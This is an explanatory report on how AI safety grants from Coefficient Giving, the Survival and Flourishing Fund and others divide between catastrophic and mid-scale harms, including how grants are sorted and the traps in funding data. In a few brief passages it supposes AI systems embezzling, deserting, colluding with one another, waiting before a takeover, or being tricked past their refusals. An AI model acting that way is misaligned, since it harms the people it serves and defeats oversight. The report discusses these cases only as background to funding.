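# How philanthropic and government AI safety funding splits between catastrophic and mid-scale harms

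## Kinds of AI harm and how grants are sorted by them

AI safety funding is the money that foundations, wealthy donors and governments spend to reduce the harm that artificial intelligence does now or might do later. It pays for machine-learning research, tests of new models, defences against engineered diseases, work on discrimination by algorithms, and a good deal of teaching and travel. The sums have grown fast. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest from a small online grant platform, lists thirteen funders that, as of November 1, were expected to give a total of about $1.85 billion in 2026. More than half of that is $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, which mainly spends the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Manifund's notes describe that billion as money for catastrophic risks, a category broader than AI. The total leaves out most government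 spending.

Funders who all speak of "AI safety" may have very different disasters in mind, so the words for size need fixing first.

### Catastrophic and mid-scale harm

Catastrophic harm means harm on the scale of human extinction, permanent loss of human control, or a global disaster from which recovery is doubtful. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) draws nearly the same boundary, dividing existential catastrophe into three separate endpoints: extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose their influence and any means of regaining it. Death tolls cannot measure permanent disempowerment, because it could happen without anyone dying.

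Mid-scale harm is serious but bounded, and a society can recover from it. Examples are a crippling cyberattack, a contained engineered outbreak, or mass job loss. In 2021 a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline led the operator to suspend the line, causing petrol shortages in the southeastern United States. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, an essay on whether lesser disasters would prompt governments to act, uses the case as a precedent for what attackers with AI might do.

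Because the test is recovery, some enormous harms count as mid-scale. COVID-19 is one, since societies recovered from it even though it caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths by the same essay's figures. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) draws the line much lower, counting as "catastrophic" a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* is closer to the sense used here, defining global catastrophic risk by events that significantly harm or set back civilisation at the global scale.

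Estimates of catastrophic AI risk depend heavily on the threshold for "catastrophic". In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 and set the threshold at, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The panel gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of reaching that level within five years if nobody adds new precautions. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a far stricter threshold, such as 800 million deaths, gave probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The definition may not explain the whole gap, because different people answered different questions. Still, a funder who cites a "10% risk of catastrophe" may mean something well short of the end of civilisation.

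### Four purposes for the money

Superhuman-alignment research is technical work to get AI systems that are more capable than people to do what people intend. The Corrigibility Research Fund, a small funder of this work, awarded $132,000 in its first round to eight of more than 100 applicants, according to Manifund. A corrigible AI system accepts correction or shutdown.

Misuse safeguards are measures that stop people from using AI to do harm. *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), lists a $37,000 grant to SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, for better AI benchmarks. These benchmarks can measure how much a model would help someone working with dangerous pathogens.

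Resilience covers anything that helps society withstand or recover from AI-related harm, regardless of the cause. Public-health agencies, for instance, fund wastewater monitoring, which can detect a pathogen before many patients see a doctor.

Near-term harm mitigation deals with harms already occurring, such as discrimination, job loss and effects on children. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in the company OpenAI, has made AI's impact on young people one focus of its grants. The foundation files that work under "AI resilience", so a funder's headings may not show which kind of harm a grant addresses.

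Two other kinds of spending, fieldbuilding and governance, serve several of these purposes at once. Fieldbuilding grants pay for training, recruitment, events and institutions. For example, BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, gives people moving into AI safety or biosecurity up to $200,000 each. Governance grants pay for work on law and policy and for the bodies that enforce them. Founders Pledge, which directs donations from entrepreneurs, made five grants in the first half of 2026, partly to give regulators the means to test advanced models.

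None of the four purposes determines the size of the harm. A sewage sampler works the same way and costs the same whether the pathogen will infect one town or end civilisation. Alignment research also applies to harms of different sizes, since the flaw that leads an AI agent to embezzle from an employer could lead a stronger system to seize power. Present-day harms could also become catastrophic. The panel that Saeri and colleagues surveyed gave inequality and unemployment an 11% chance of causing catastrophic harm, using the lower threshold for catastrophe, even with cost-effective precautions. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes both the familiar sudden catastrophe and an accumulative one, in which smaller harms build up until society collapses.

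### Two views of severity

On the bimodal view, AI failures will be either minor or total. The forum discussion *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios?* opens with the argument that there is only a "very narrow range" of capability between systems too weak to do frightening damage and systems too clever to fail at a takeover. A system inside that range would probably realise this and wait. Someone who believes this has reason to fund alignment research or a halt to development, and little else, because ordinary institutions can absorb minor failures and stockpiles would not help against total ones. On the continuous view, harms will come in every size between. One commenter in the discussion expects AI employees that embezzle, AI soldiers that desert, and an occasional high-profile disaster. People who hold this view have more reason to fund misuse safeguards and resilience,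 which help most against mid-sized harms.

The disagreement is largely about whether weaker AI harms will give society enough warning to prepare for stronger ones. In the published conversation *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects progress gradual enough for society to build an "immune system" against weak versions of each problem before strong ones arrive. He wants governments to spend heavily on pandemics, and prefers screening the materials for making pathogens to pausing AI. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, doubts that the warnings will come in time. She thinks companies may apply AI almost entirely to their own research, so that the outside world first meets it when it is already very strong, and that powerful misaligned systems might work together instead of keeping one another in check. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* is more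 pessimistic still. It calls for action now to stop the race to superintelligence, and describes a turn to resilience after a disaster as one way that pressure for restraint could fade.

The expert survey gives some support to the continuous view, though less than it appears to. In MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap*, each expert spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, and the panel put substantial weight on the middle levels as well as the top. But the published curves are averages, which would also be smooth if each expert were certain of a different size of harm. The top level also begins at a million deaths, so it includes both a bad pandemic and extinction.

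Someone who holds the continuous view might still spend mostly on the most extreme harms. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, warns that losses could become heavy-tailed, meaning that rare, very large events dominate the expected loss. For example, if each tenfold increase in damage is half as likely as the step below, each step adds five times as much to the expected loss as the one before. The largest harms would then deserve most of the attention, even though small ones are far more common.

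A neighbouring argument in philosophy is easy to confuse with this one. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) examines a thesis it names Dichotomy: that the long-run future will almost certainly be worth either close to nothing or close to some very high value. The thesis concerns the worth of the whole future, where the bimodal view concerns the size of AI failures. To test it, the paper splits the value of an action x, compared with doing nothing useful (b), into two parts:

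(P_x − P_b) K_b + P_x (K_x − K_b)

P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if the world avoids it. In the paper's example, a world government cuts the risk of extinction from 1% to zero but makes every later age 5% worse. With K_b set at 1, the gain from the lower risk is +0.01 and the loss from the worse future is −0.05, so the government does net harm. If Dichotomy were true, changes in K would hardly ever matter. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post making the same argument, defends a weaker version of Dichotomy, in which most bad arrangements that could become permanent would leave the future less than a tenth as good. A funder can therefore expect AI failures of every size and still pay only to prevent catastrophe, on the ground that harms from which society recovers barely change the distant future.

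### The sorting rule

A grant goes in the category named in its stated purpose. If two are named, half the money goes in each. General support, which the recipient may spend as it sees fit, is categorized by the recipient's published agenda. Fieldbuilding and governance grants are listed under their own headings, outside the four categories.

Three invented grants show the rule at work.

- A foundation gives $2 million for software that checks orders of synthetic DNA against known dangerous sequences. The purpose is to stop someone from making a pathogen, perhaps with an AI model's help, so the whole sum counts as misuse safeguards.
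- A second donor gives $3 million to fit air filters in schools and clinics. Filters do nothing to prevent an attack and a lot to limit the spread afterwards, which makes this resilience. Had the donor asked for filters and DNA screening together, $1.5 million would go to each, whatever the internal budget.
- A university group receives $1 million in general support, and its website describes research on supervising systems that outperform their supervisors. That is superhuman-alignment research. If the donor had earmarked the money for a summer school, it would be fieldbuilding.

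*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* is a precedent for reading agendas. It used organisations' websites to sort the 89 that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker focused on long-term survival, recommended that year. Sorting by recipient alone is quicker, but it would count the summer school as research.

Sorting grants by the funder's programme headings would be worse, because a funder can put the same work under different headings. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* page lists $300,000 in 2025 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety under "Special Initiatives", and $150,000 in 2026 for the same dialogues under a heading about democracy and rights.

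The rule is rough when it splits a grant evenly between two purposes and one of them is minor. It is least reliable for general support, because recipients may not spend the money according to their agendas. For example, Open Philanthropy's entry for its $1,610,178 grant to SeedAI lists only "General Support" as the purpose.

### Traps in the data

A funder's giving can be measured by its pledges (money promised in public), commitments (money approved for a named recipient), or disbursements (money paid out). Manifund cites a press report of September 29, 2026, that the OpenAI Foundation had announced $815 million across all its programmes, approved agreements worth more than $750 million, and paid out nearly $200 million, about a quarter of the amount announced.

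Multi-year grants distort annual totals. Coefficient Giving's $25.6 million grant to BlueDot Impact, awarded in 2025, covers three years, or about $8.5 million a year. Counting it all in 2025 overstates that year's funding and understates funding in the next two. The German investor Jan Beckers has committed €50 million over "three to seven years", which could mean anywhere from about €7 million to €17 million a year.

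Regranting, in which a donor gives a budget to someone else who chooses the recipients, can work well for young organisations. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026), four regrantors provided the first $143,000 for the research group Timaeus in 2023, and Timaeus later merged into Resolution, the recipient of a $160 million grant from Coefficient. But regranting also makes double counting easy, because the original donor reports a gift to the intermediary and the intermediary reports a gift to the project. BlueDot, for example, receives money from Coefficient and had made $9.15 million in grants of its own by November 1, 2026. Manifund thinks this double counting is too small to change the overall picture. That is probably true of the grand total but less certain within a single category, where a few million dollars can change the ranking.

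Funders leave some of the grants they announce out of their databases. Coefficient's database omits $160 million for Resolution, more than $70 million for Redwood Research, and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. Together these come to at least $240 million, about as much as Coefficient's main AI fund listed for 2026 up to November 1. Published totals can also shrink. The 2025 figure for another Coefficient fund fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million in two weeks, apparently because staff had re-dated or reclassified grants.

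### The two public compilations

Most of these discrepancies are visible only because Manifund tracks them. Its Funder Bulletin profiles each of the thirteen funders, listing 2025 giving, expected 2026 giving, staff numbers, and notes on where each figure came from. Manifund wrote it mainly for people who want to apply for grants, donate or work in grantmaking, and warns that the numbers are often best guesses. The bulletin describes the funders' priorities but does not break down their budgets by purpose.

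Manifund's *Trace* is a database of individual grants, compiled from funders' websites, tax filings and recipients' disclosures. According to *Announcing Trace*, it held $2.8 billion of AI safety funding in more than 4,500 grants at its launch in August 2026. By November 1 it held $3.5 billion in more than 4,900 grants. Some of that growth may be old grants newly found, so it doesn't show how fast giving rose. For funders that publish little, Trace includes lump estimates, which it labels as estimates. For example, it itemises 9% of the $47 million it shows for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a pool for urgent grants. Readers can't use the database and the bulletin to check each other, because both come from Manifund, which is also one of the thirteen funders.

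Trace also lets users break down funding by cause. Manifund cautions that AI assigns most of the cause tags and that they may be inaccurate. The tags are good enough for finding grants, but sorting grants by kind of harm requires reading the wording of each one.

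## Coefficient Giving, the largest private funder

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, researches causes and chooses grants on behalf of wealthy donors. Most of the money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Tuna explains in an account published by Stanford PACS, a university centre on philanthropy, that the couple decided not to give Good Ventures its own grantmaking staff. Instead, they worked with the charity evaluator GiveWell to create a separate organisation whose research other donors could also use.

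Coefficient funds several causes, including AI, and directed more than $1 billion across all of them in 2025, according to chief executive Alexander Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Over $200 million of that came from donors other than Good Ventures. Coefficient has committed $4.5 billion for 2026 through 2028 to the global health programmes that GiveWell recommends (Reid, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, 2026). Of that, $1 billion is for 2026, about as much as Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety this year.

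### Yearly totals

Emily Oehlsen, Coefficient Giving's president, published totals for AI and biosecurity in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026). The figures are commitments, not disbursements.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion expected for the full year |
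| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million by September |

In August 2026, Coefficient committed $352 million to its AI work, slightly more than in all of 2025. This growth seems to have exceeded its plans. In March, Berger had warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, because some staff would spend their time starting new organisations, which can use little money at first. In a call for proposals earlier in the year, Coefficient said it expected to direct more than $100 million to biosecurity, and it had passed that amount by September.

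Technical research accounts for much of the earlier growth. Coefficient gave it $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. If Oehlsen's totals include those figures, the technical share rose from about 27% to 45%.

The totals probably exclude AI policy. Oehlsen names the three kinds of work they cover, and policy is not one of them. She mentions it separately, as the work that Caleb Watney has joined to lead in Washington. According to Coefficient's newsletters, Watney also oversees government relations and a fund for economic growth, so policy appears to have its own management and perhaps its own budget. If the totals do exclude policy, Coefficient spends more on AI than the published figure, by an unknown amount.

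Oehlsen's $1 billion is also hard to reconcile with Manifund's description of the same sum as money for catastrophic risks in general, because she lists biosecurity in addition to it. By her wording, AI and biosecurity together should total at least $1.15 billion this year. Fieldbuilding may explain some of the confusion, because one training programme can prepare people for either field.

Coefficient's public grants database shows much less than the expected $1 billion. On November 1, the main AI fund's total for 2026 was less than half that amount, even after adding announced grants that the database omits. Oehlsen does not discuss the database. The most likely reasons for the rest of the gap are that staff publish grants some time after approving them, that they file some fieldbuilding grants under other funds, and that the $1 billion is a forecast for the full year, which had two months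 left.

Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*, an online reference page, puts the funder's 2024 AI safety spending at about $50 million, less than a third of the $168 million that Coefficient reports. The lower figure is close to the $46 million for technical research alone, so it may leave out security and fieldbuilding.

### The largest recent grants

Five large grants that Coefficient or the recipients announced in 2026 add up to about $358 million, around a third of the year's expected total.

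| Recipient | Commitment | Period | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160 million | not stated | superhuman-alignment research |
| Redwood Research | over $70 million | two years | superhuman-alignment research |
| Epoch AI | $68 million | three years | fieldbuilding |
| Kairos | $50 million | two years | fieldbuilding |
| Jacob Tsimerman's institute | $10 million | initial grant | fieldbuilding |

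Sorted this way, about 64% of the money goes to alignment research and 36% to fieldbuilding. None goes to misuse safeguards, resilience or near-term harms. But the five are a poor sample of the whole portfolio because Oehlsen picked four of them to illustrate ambition and speed.

The Resolution grant is Coefficient's largest for AI safety, but part of it may never be paid out. Resolution says that $108 million is a base and that the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the research needs. Without the conditional part, alignment's share of the five grants falls to 58%. The base also includes a small budget for regranting to other alignment researchers, which could cause slight double counting.

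Redwood Research is a technical laboratory, and its grant funds a general expansion of its research on keeping advanced AI systems under human control. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, puts the grant at $36 million. That may be the annual amount, since $70 million or a little more over two years works out to about $36 million a year.

Epoch AI is the hardest of the five to classify. It tracks how fast AI is advancing through benchmarks and public data, and Coefficient's renewal will let it roughly triple its capacity and start new work on the economics of AI. Its data can help an alignment researcher choose a problem or a labour ministry plan for job losses. It counts here as fieldbuilding because it serves several purposes. Counting it as governance instead would move $68 million but leave the four main categories unchanged.

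Kairos runs a research training programme called SPAR, supports university groups, and holds workshops for people considering a career in AI safety or biosecurity. It grew from three staff in January 2026 to 12 by the time it announced the grant. SPAR's latest round drew 6,000 applications, up from 2,400 six months earlier. Kairos could identify about 80 former participants who now work full-time at core AI safety organisations, though it can't be sure how many would have done so anyway.

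Kairos's founders used to worry that training young people would produce results too late if powerful AI came soon. They once estimated a delay of one to three years for their most promising participants, and now estimate five to nine months. If the new estimate is right, even a funder who expects transformative AI within a few years can reasonably spend on training.

Tsimerman's institute is meant to encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. This recruitment is fieldbuilding, even if most of the recruits end up in alignment research.

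Coefficient's resilience spending is in biosecurity. Berger describes a plan with four parts: protective equipment such as reusable respirators, buildings that hinder the spread of disease, systems that can detect unknown pathogens, and rapid development of treatments and vaccines. The plan is meant to reduce catastrophic risk. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs the programme, has argued that cheap measures such as masks, air filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light could remove most of the existential risk from biology, according to Coefficient's newsletters. The same respirators would also protect nurses in a pandemic the size of COVID-19, so the programme does more for mid-scale harm than its stated aim suggests.

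### What Resolution is trying to do

Resolution launched in 2026 under the name Sequent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK government's AI Security Institute, leads it, and the rest of the founding team comes from that institute's alignment group and from Timaeus. The founders plan to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. At launch they hoped to raise an initial $100–150 million, and Coefficient's grant alone exceeds that.

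The problem is generalisation. Developers can observe how a model behaves in training and in their own tests, but not how a system far more capable than people will behave on long tasks in the real world. Good behaviour in training and tests does not guarantee good behaviour there. Resolution considers most safety work at AI companies reactive because the methods work but nobody has a principled account of when they will fail. It wants grounds for confidence before anyone trains a superintelligent system.

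A better theory of how neural networks learn could supply some. Timaeus works on singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that connects what a network learns with the geometry of its possible internal settings. With a good enough theory, researchers could use the training data and procedure to rule out some kinds of behaviour without testing for them in every situation. Resolution thinks a partial theory could already improve the later stages of training for current models, and doesn't expect a complete one.

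The team is also looking for asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a training method reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level if quantities such as training time and data are large enough. Theorists have proved such results for some reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn by trial and reward, but not for neural networks. Resolution intends to prove them for neural networks under simplifying assumptions, then make real training match those assumptions as closely as it can.

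One candidate is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge who could not settle the question alone. A theorist might show that debate is safe at equilibrium, where no debater gains by changing strategy. That proof would be useless if practical training never reached the equilibrium, and a learning theorist might be able to determine whether it does. Resolution puts many lines of research in one organisation mainly because of such gaps between specialisms.

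AI systems are meant to do much of the mathematics and many of the experiments. Checking ideas with both proofs and experiments should catch more false progress, because an idea that passes one check may fail the other.

The plan could easily fail. Resolution knows of no single approach that is highly likely to work. It is also not confident that automated research will help in time, because errors in judging what is worth proving are hard to detect. Resolution may also draw experienced researchers away from smaller groups that need them. Its founders would consider clear evidence that alignment is hard a useful result, and they stayed outside the AI companies partly so they could publicize it loudly.

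### What Coefficient asks for

In 2025 Coefficient invited proposals for technical AI safety research, with about $40 million to give according to Longterm Wiki. The guide for applicants, Coefficient Giving's *TAIS RFP* (2025), describes 21 research areas, with stars on the favourites and daggers on those where proposals face a high bar. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* sorts the areas into five groups:

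- adversarial machine learning, which involves attacking models on purpose to find their weaknesses;
- sophisticated misbehaviour in language models, such as deception;
- model transparency, or ways to see what is going on inside a model;
- trust from first principles, which is the nearest to Resolution's theoretical work;
- alternative approaches to reducing the risks.

The call aimed to develop safety techniques for AI agents of roughly human ability, and techniques that could still work on superintelligence. Most of the money therefore belongs under superhuman-alignment research, though the first aim may not fit there because an agent of human ability is not yet superhuman. Adversarial research also helps against misuse, because a trick that makes a model reveal bad behaviour to a researcher may also let a criminal get round its refusals.

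A smaller call in 2026, Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on global health and wellbeing in an era of transformative AI, offered $10–30 million for work on outcomes "not catastrophic or human extinction-level but still discontinuous". Staff explicitly distinguished it from the fund for catastrophic AI risks. Their example projects include finding new sources of tax for poorer countries as income from labour shrinks, redesigning cash transfers for people who lose work, and tracking jobs in call centres and transcription every quarter. Preparing tax and welfare systems for a shock is resilience, while tracking jobs as they disappear is closer to near-term harm mitigation. Some other examples, such as building up clinical trials so that new drugs reach poor countries sooner, would spread AI's benefits and fit none of the four categories.

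This call is the clearest case of Coefficient funding work on mid-scale harm from AI itself. Its upper limit of $30 million is about 3% of the year's expected AI safety commitments.

Project Tailwind, which Coefficient launched in September to find founders for new AI safety organisations, has a far higher funding limit. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists funding of $200,000 to $2 million for trying out an idea, $2–20 million for launching an organisation, and $20 million to $200 million or more for scaling one up. Staff automatically filter out proposals that do not directly concern catastrophic risks from AI. In its call for governance work, Coefficient similarly excludes projects without "likely major relevance" to those risks. A plan to protect hospitals from ordinary ransomware would presumably fail both tests, though one that linked the attacks to a wider collapse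 might pass.

### Stated views on severity and timelines

Coefficient's leaders think that AI could cause a global catastrophe and that the time to prevent it may be short. Coefficient Giving's 2025 technical *Request for Proposals* said that many researchers and developers expected human-level AI within a decade, and urged preparation for systems that might pursue goals of their own. In September 2026, Oehlsen wrote that transformative AI might arrive within the next few years. She had come to expect it sooner because of progress in AI capabilities, AI agents that write software, the leading companies' revenue growth, and her daily use of the tools. She wrote that she was uncertain, and that most of Coefficient's work would be worth doing even if the technology took much longer.

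Berger came to this view slowly. He spent most of his career at Coefficient Giving on global health, and he writes in his letter that he at first doubted AI risk was as important or as tractable as his colleagues thought. For several years he half expected AI progress to slow down, but it did not. He now assumes by default that fast progress will continue, though he notes in a footnote that extrapolating from recent trends is also how bubbles form.

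Neither gives a probability of catastrophe. The strongest statement on Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* page is that AI safety is perhaps "the most important problem of our time". Without numbers, an outsider can tell that Coefficient takes catastrophe seriously but not whether it considers one likely. Three staff members known for their work on big-picture AI strategy, Tom Davidson, Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, left in 2025, and Berger describes rebuilding an AI research team as a possible priority for 2026.

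Coefficient Giving's leaders also do not say outright how common they expect lesser failures to be. The Tailwind page cites accident investigation in aviation, disease surveillance in medicine and deposit insurance in banking as models for AI. Those institutions deal mostly with failures that society survives and learns from, which fits the continuous view better than the bimodal one. This is only an analogy, however, and judging how well the grants match the views requires comparing the portfolios.

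Moskovitz said that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down and stop racing, according to a New York Times article excerpted in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). He and Tuna were early investors in Anthropic. In early 2025 they moved their stake, now worth billions of dollars, to a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally from selling it. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit.

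### One donor's judgement

When one funder supplies more than half of a field's money, its opinions can determine which research gets done. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares this to a monopsony, a market with a single buyer. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find where money and time do the most good.) The comparison fits AI safety less well than farm animal welfare, where the post describes Coefficient as the predominant or only funder. AI safety also has Longview Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and several smaller funders, one of which handles some of Moskovitz's own giving. But a large new organisation may have no other source of funding at first, as with Resolution, whose only funder for now is Coefficient.

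Relying on one funder has slowed the field before. Peter Favaloro, who made technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, conceded in an earlier forum discussion that a shortage of grantmakers had held the programme back for a year or two, partly because the organisation struggled to hire them. The shortage affected researchers across the field. Favaloro added that when his team looked for projects it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent ones ready for funding, so more grantmakers might not have helped as much as critics supposed.

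AI safety still has very few grantmakers. Hazell (2026) estimated in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that 30 to 60 people in the world do the job. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient's AI teams, tells applicants that they would probably direct more than $30 million in grants in their first year. Coefficient has also made approval easier. A typical grant now needs the active agreement of only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, and Tsimerman's came through 12 days after the first conversation. Fast decisions make sense if time is short, but they give colleagues fewer chances to object.

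A funder's influence can extend to its recipients' plans. In announcing its grant, Kairos thanked Coefficient's staff for "substantially shaping the strategy" behind its expansion. Kairos meant this as praise, and good advice from a funder who sees the whole field is useful. Berger warns against treating recipients almost as subcontractors. He sees value in funding whatever is cost-effective enough, because this keeps a funder open to what recipients know. But he also wants his staff to take charge of whole problems, and he tries to balance the two approaches.

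Sympathetic commentary on Coefficient Giving tends to come from people with ties to it. For example, *Grantmaking for AI safety*, an 80,000 Hours guide that encourages readers to become grantmakers, opens by disclosing that Coefficient is 80,000 Hours' main funder and the writer's former employer.

Coefficient's answer is to bring in more donors. It chose its new name to mark that change, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that it would give free advice to anyone wanting to donate significant sums. According to Berger's letter, the partnerships team grew from two people to ten, and the money from other donors more than doubled in 2025. This answers only half of the criticism. More donors would protect recipients if Moskovitz and Tuna lost interest, but if the new donors all follow Coefficient's recommendations, the same few people still choose the projects. The forum post's title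 calls for a second Coefficient, with staff who could disagree with the first.

### The expected wave of new money

The staff and founders of AI companies, many of whom are newly rich, may come to rival Coefficient Giving's judgement about what to fund. Berger told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that he expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, which he puts at four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Stan points out that the figure is a projection and that it assumed both Anthropic and OpenAI would go public.

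Anthropic went public in November 2026. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company has pledged 5% of its shares and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. Pillai's *The Fine Print of AI Philanthropy* values the company's 5% at $48 billion. These are pledges of stock, so their value will change with the share price until someone sells the shares.

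Nobody knows how much will go to AI safety. *From Carnegie to Claude* (The New Indian Express, 2026) notes that many of Anthropic's founders and staff have ties to effective altruism, which favours AI safety and global health. But *AI workers just got together and donated $40 million* (Fore, 2026) describes an early sign that money may go elsewhere. After a popular technology podcast took up the subject, a group of AI workers donated to improve the lives of chickens, pigs and other farm animals.

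Oehlsen cites the forecast, along with short timelines, as a reason for Coefficient to expand now. Oehlsen's reasoning is that organisations need time to hire and plan, so a dollar today is worth more than a dollar in two years, and a bigger field will be able to use the later money well. This makes the jump to $1 billion a weaker sign of rising alarm than it looks, because a funder whose fears had not changed might still spend early to prepare for other donors. The higher spending may also be temporary, since in a September call for new global health funds, Coefficient described its current increase in giving as a "one-off surge" from Good Ventures.

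Stan argues that, with the new money, independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on the valuations of the companies being scrutinized. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely those valuations are to fall by about 80% within two years, and suspects that Moskovitz's wealth is heavily exposed to such a fall too. One commenter thought the danger was "not that low". Another suggested that a crash might matter less than it seems, because if AI stalled, each dollar for safety would also be worth much less.

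## The Survival and Flourishing Fund and other funders focused on catastrophe

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) relies mostly on part-time evaluators and an algorithm to choose its grants, whereas Coefficient Giving pays staff to do this. Its main funder since 2019 has been Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, and Dustin Moskovitz joined him in 2026. SFF has organised about $216 million in gifts and grants, according to Manifund, and most of the grants go to reducing existential risk from AI.

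### How the S-Process works

SFF calls its method the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". The first step is a smaller, faster award called a Speculation Grant. About 40 people, called Speculators, can each approve these grants from a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000. Tallinn or an SFF adviser picks the Speculators. SFF tells applicants that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a Speculation Grant. One Speculator's support is therefore enough to get a project into the round, and projects without it rarely get in.

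Evaluators, whom SFF calls Recommenders, then assess each application by specifying a marginal utility function, a curve that shows how much good each additional dollar would do. For example, the first $100,000 might hire an essential researcher, while the fifth $100,000 might only pay for a nicer office. Recommenders discuss the applications and revise their curves during the round.

The Funder, meaning the donor, also draws curves, which show how much the Funder values letting each Recommender direct a further dollar. Software combines the two sets of curves by simulating many ways of delegating the money. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), the Funder could then adjust the final amounts.

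As a simplified example of how the curves interact, suppose a Funder has $300,000 to give away in $100,000 slices. Two evaluators, Ana and Ben, have scored an alignment lab and a DNA-screening project.

| Value of each further $100,000 | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, for the lab | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Ana, for screening | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Ben, for the lab | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Ben, for screening | 10 | 8 | 6 |

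The Funder has also scored the evaluators. Letting Ana direct a first slice is worth 10, a second 7 and a third 3. Ben's scores are 9, 6 and 2. The software always picks the highest remaining score, so Ana directs the first slice (10), Ben the second (9) and Ana the third (7).

Ana gives the first slice to the lab, which she scores at 10, compared with 5 for screening. Ben gives the second to screening, which he scores at 10, compared with 2 for more money to the lab. Ana scores a second slice for the lab at 8 and a second slice for screening at 3, so she gives the third slice to the lab. The lab ends up with $200,000 and the screening project with $100,000.

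If the Funder had swapped the two evaluators' scores, Ben would have directed two slices and the result would have been reversed. Averaging the evaluators would also have reversed it. The averages are 6.5, 5 and 1.5 for the lab and 7.5, 5.5 and 4 for screening, so screening would have received two of the three slices. SFF does use such an average, but only as one extra simulated evaluator, the Synthetic Mean Recommender.

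The method therefore favours projects that one trusted evaluator strongly supports over projects that every evaluator mildly likes. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, received a recommendation of $1,607,000. Evaluators in one group accounted for $1,561,000 of it and those in another for $46,000. The smaller amount does not necessarily mean that the second group disliked MIRI. Two of its six evaluators, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, run MIRI, and in an earlier round the rules barred evaluators from funding organisations where they had a conflict of interest. The others also had less reason to contribute once the first group had paid for most of what MIRI could use.

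Nobody in the process has to state how likely extinction is. An evaluator who fears an AI takeover might still give an alignment lab a low score because it already has enough money or its staff seem weak.

### The 2025 round

SFF recommended $34.33 million in 2025, well above its estimate of $10–20 million. When it announced the results, recipients had received only about $6 million of this, through Speculation Grants. Another $9.7 million, or 28% of the total, was in matching pledges, which Tallinn would pay only if other donors gave too. The algorithm boosted applicants who accepted a matching pledge by counting the outside money they would have to raise. SFF hoped this would make recipients less dependent on a single donor.

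About 86% of the money in this round went to AI and 7% to biosecurity, according to the outside breakdown, which assigned each recipient one or two causes based on its website. The rest went to causes such as fertility, longevity and forecasting. These shares are midpoints between a minimum and a maximum. The minimum for a cause counted only grants to organisations that clearly worked mainly on it, and the maximum added the full grant of every organisation that did some work on it. The range for AI was narrow, from $28.2 million to $30.6 million.

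For biosecurity the minimum was $2,254,000, which equals the sum of a $1.5 million grant to SecureDNA, which screens orders of synthetic DNA, and a $754,000 grant to SecureBio. Without the SecureDNA grant, the category would have shrunk by more than half. The largest category, "AI", is also too broad to show what kind of harm the money addresses, because it includes mathematicians working on alignment, lobbyists and a training centre for journalists.

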